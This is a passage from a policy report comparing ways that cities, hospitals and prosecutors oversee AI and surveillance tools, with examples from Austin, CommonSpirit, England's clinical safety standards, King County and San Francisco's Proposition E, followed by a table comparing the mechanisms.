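The auditors made their most useful finding by comparing the purchase documents with the council's resolution. The resolution barred police from sharing the data except under strict conditions. The city's contract with Flock gave the company a "perpetual" license to use anonymous data drawn from the system, including for "crime prevention efforts", and let it disclose the city's data to other law enforcement agencies for investigations. The company promised to strip out personal information, but the contract didn't define the term. If the company kept data that could help to identify a driver, police elsewhere could demand it for purposes the council had ruled out, such as immigration enforcement.

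One person with the authority to see both the contract and the use policy can find a conflict like this by reading them, without an access log. Any city with a shared plate reader system could do this check in a few days.

Acting on the finding was harder. The auditors advised the city to change the contract, but only as an additional observation. Their formal recommendation, which the police chief had to answer item by item, covered only the quarterly audits. The chief agreed to all of it but did not address the contract, and may not have been the right person to renegotiate it. The council's auditor knew about the problem, but nobody was made responsible for fixing it, so the arrangement failed the middle step of the test. The city let its Flock contract lapse at the end of June 2025, amid wider opposition to the cameras, so nobody learned whether the company would have accepted better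 terms.

Austin was still ahead of many departments. Of the seven the auditors compared, Dallas and San Antonio did not audit their readers. Fort Worth and Houston left the audits to staff who ran the program. Only Minneapolis and Seattle had someone outside the police do the regular audits.

### Hospital committees that can refuse or stop a tool

Hospitals have an advantage over cities because their buyers and users work for the same organization and can sit on the same committee. Whether that helps depends on whether the committee can refuse a tool or only advise. Parker and colleagues describe how executives who want a tool against a committee's advice might ask it to find ways to reduce the risks. This may make the tool safer, but it also shows people that the committee's advice is negotiable.

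CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has one of the few committees reviewing AI with a published count of refusals. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*, the committee has 25 members from fields including technology, medicine, ethics and finance, and has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. CommonSpirit uses 260 AI tools. If all of them went through the committee, it refused about one proposal in 16.

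That rate is hard to interpret, because a low one could mean that the committee is lenient or that staff have learned not to bring it bad ideas. Some of the 260 tools may be older than the committee. The figures come from the system's own chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, speaking at an industry conference, and they don't include a count of tools that the committee withdrew after launch.

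One refusal did involve a supplier already under contract. CommonSpirit was renegotiating its contract for software that drafts notes from patients' visits, and the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data. Barchi described the answer as "You know what? You're out." A renewal is the one time after launch when a buyer regains its full bargaining power and also knows how the tool behaves, so someone who has used the tool should take part in the negotiation. This change in practice repairs both the second and last steps, since the people who knew of the problem could act on it.

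A committee meets too seldom to catch small errors, though. Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, a Utah-based system of 33 hospitals, described a summarizing tool that turned a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Intermountain has made every existing board committee responsible for AI rather than having a separate AI committee, and its review teams aim to decide on each proposal within 30 days. Such a deadline keeps staff from going around the process, but 30 days is probably too short to compare a prediction tool's scores with what happened to patients.

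Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied audit each tool on a schedule so that they can update or retire any that has become less useful. Others name a person to monitor each tool. The researchers don't report how many tools either practice removed. Those counts would also help other buyers if somebody recorded why each tool was removed. Federal agencies mostly haven't recorded their reasons for dropping tools, and VA lost what it had learned from the suicide prevention software it abandoned.

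### England's paired safety standards

Two national standards in England set matching duties for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organization that deploys it. Both predate the current wave of AI and cover health IT generally. Each requires the organization it covers to appoint a qualified clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and argue in a safety case that the remaining risks are acceptable.

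The hospital's documents are supposed to build on the maker's. The maker of a note-writing tool might record the hazard that the software omits a drug allergy, and state that a clinician must check each draft. The hospital would start from that entry and ask whether its own clinicians have time to check. If night staff tend to sign drafts unread, the hospital has a hazard that the maker could not have known about, and its safety officer has to deal with it before launch. VA had no equivalent documents when its clinicians started drafting notes with general chatbots.

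This fixes the middle step, because the maker's knowledge goes to a named recipient at the hospital. It also gives the hospital's safety officer a document to send back when the maker's assumptions turn out to be wrong. However, each organization largely assesses itself, so a buyer who checks only that a safety case exists may not be able to tell a poor one from a good one.

For AI, the standards have mostly produced a rule that hospitals spend time on. Making every user responsible for its own deployment naturally leads to the repeated approvals that slowed the national program for chest scans. Each trust has to do its own half of the work, but it shouldn't need to rewrite the maker's half.

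### A prosecutor who would not accept AI-written reports

Sometimes the useful check comes from a body that neither bought the tool nor runs it. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept reports that officers wrote with the help of AI. Such tools draft reports from the audio of an officer's body camera. The office had seen an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. Officers have to swear that their reports are true, and a defense lawyer who finds one invented detail can use it to attack the rest of the case.

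The prosecutor's refusal was a precise remedy because it did not require cancelling anyone's contract, and police could keep the software for work that never reaches court. It put little burden on the prosecutor's office, while officers lost whatever time the software had saved them. The refusal repaired the last step of the test by giving someone who sees the tool's output every day a power they can use.

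Sending back AI-written police reports works only if the prosecutor knows that software wrote them. Police can leave out their use of AI, and several Milwaukee police reports never mentioned facial recognition. The prosecutor's office found a fault and adopted a rule, but what officers did afterward is much harder to establish. Few other bodies could copy this approach, because most people affected by an AI tool cannot send its output back. Judges can, and a hospital might be able to return an AI-written summary that arrives with a transferred patient.

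### Giving both powers to one body

A simpler response would be to have one body both buy and run the system. If the police chose and ran their own tools, they could not blame the council for a bad purchase, and the council could not claim not to know how officers used them. San Francisco moved partway in this direction in March 2024, when voters passed Proposition E.

Police there no longer need an approved policy for body-worn cameras, or for drones in vehicle pursuits, even if facial recognition software analyzes the drone's video. They can install public cameras with only the police chief's authorization. They can also try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before proposing a policy for it, and then keep using it until the Board of Supervisors approves or rejects the policy.

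Speed is a good argument for a trial. San Francisco passed its surveillance law in June 2019, but the supervisors did not adopt the first use policy until July 2021. A trial also helps because a buyer learns most about a tool after signing. After a year, the supervisors could judge a drone program by what it had done instead of by a forecast.

But the supervisors would judge the tool after the police had trained officers and built cases on it, and if the supervisors did nothing, the police would keep it. A similar rule for older tools is why the police had 22 without a policy more than five years after the 2019 law. A trial that ended automatically unless the supervisors renewed it would be nearly as quick to start and would give the police a reason to submit a policy on time.

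The San Francisco Controller's Office warned that the exemptions increased the risk of officers monitoring people inappropriately or profiling them by race or religion. The auditors reported no cases of this, but the policies and reports they tested dated from before voters adopted Proposition E. Nobody has shown that the measure made the police more effective or that it led to abuse.

The other argument for a single body is that it makes responsibility clear, and San Francisco's plate readers show the appeal. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that the city's police keep photos longer than other cities in the region do, and that they say an ordinance the supervisors approved in 2023 leaves them no choice. The supervisors can change the ordinance, and the police, who draft their own use policies, could presumably propose a change.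 Each can therefore wait for the other to act, which could not happen if one body were in charge.

Organizations that already control both purchase and use give little support to joining them. VA controls both but still had no way to learn about its chatbots' errors. Milwaukee's police chief sets the department's policy, yet the department used borrowed facial recognition without the civilian commission's knowledge. San Francisco's sheriff and district attorney may be using their exempt tools well, but they publish no policies or reports that would let anyone check.

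The three-step test helps explain this. In the invented city where staff misused a search tool 100 times, someone learned of 60 misuses, and a body with power corrected 9. Suppose the city now gives both powers to the police department, so that every misuse the department learns of has reached a body with power. Suppose also that the department has a usable remedy six times in ten instead of three. It would then correct the same 9 misuses if it learned of only 15, a quarter as many as before.

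The calculation works only for misuse that the department recognizes as misuse. When the police order the conduct themselves, as they did with San Diego's internal affairs searches, a single body that both buys and runs the system won't correct it, however much it knows, so the outside check matters most in these cases.

Mountain View needed both the chief's power to pause the cameras and the council's power to cancel the contract. That suggests the department should keep making quick operating decisions, and an outsider should have the right to read its logs and contracts. San José and Austin each have part of that arrangement.

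### The mechanisms compared

The evidence column gives the best result that anyone has documented for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Power needed | Cost | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review built into purchasing | Reviewers can block a contract | Reviewers' time and slower purchases | Practice changed: a city refused a product | Misses free accounts and AI that vendors add to existing software |
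| Risk tiers and use plans | A privacy office can reject or limit a use | Several specialist staff | Rule adopted | The purpose of a tool changes after the review |
| Outside checks of access logs | Full access to the logs | Staff time that grows with the number of searches | Fault found: missing case numbers | Passes searches that an approved agency runs for someone else, and reports come late |
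| Shared contract terms | Enough leverage to walk away | Little, since the text is free | Rule adopted, in part | Vendors refuse, and small purchases skip negotiation |
| Police audits that a city auditor checks | A council order and an independent auditor | Police and auditor time every quarter | Practice changed: officers must give a reason for each search | Relies on officers' own records, and no one had to act on the contract advice |
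| Hospital committee | A veto, including at renewal | Senior staff time | Practice changed: a system dropped a vendor | Executives can overrule a committee that only advises |
| Paired standards for maker and user | National rules that bind both | A trained clinician and a safety file at each organization | Rule adopted | Organizations assess themselves and repeat one another's work |
| Refusal by a later user | Control over something the tool's user needs | Little for the body that refuses | Fault found: an error in a report | Fails if nobody discloses that AI was involved |
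| One body with both powers | A change in the law | Loss of the outside check | Rule adopted | Cannot correct conduct that the body itself approves |
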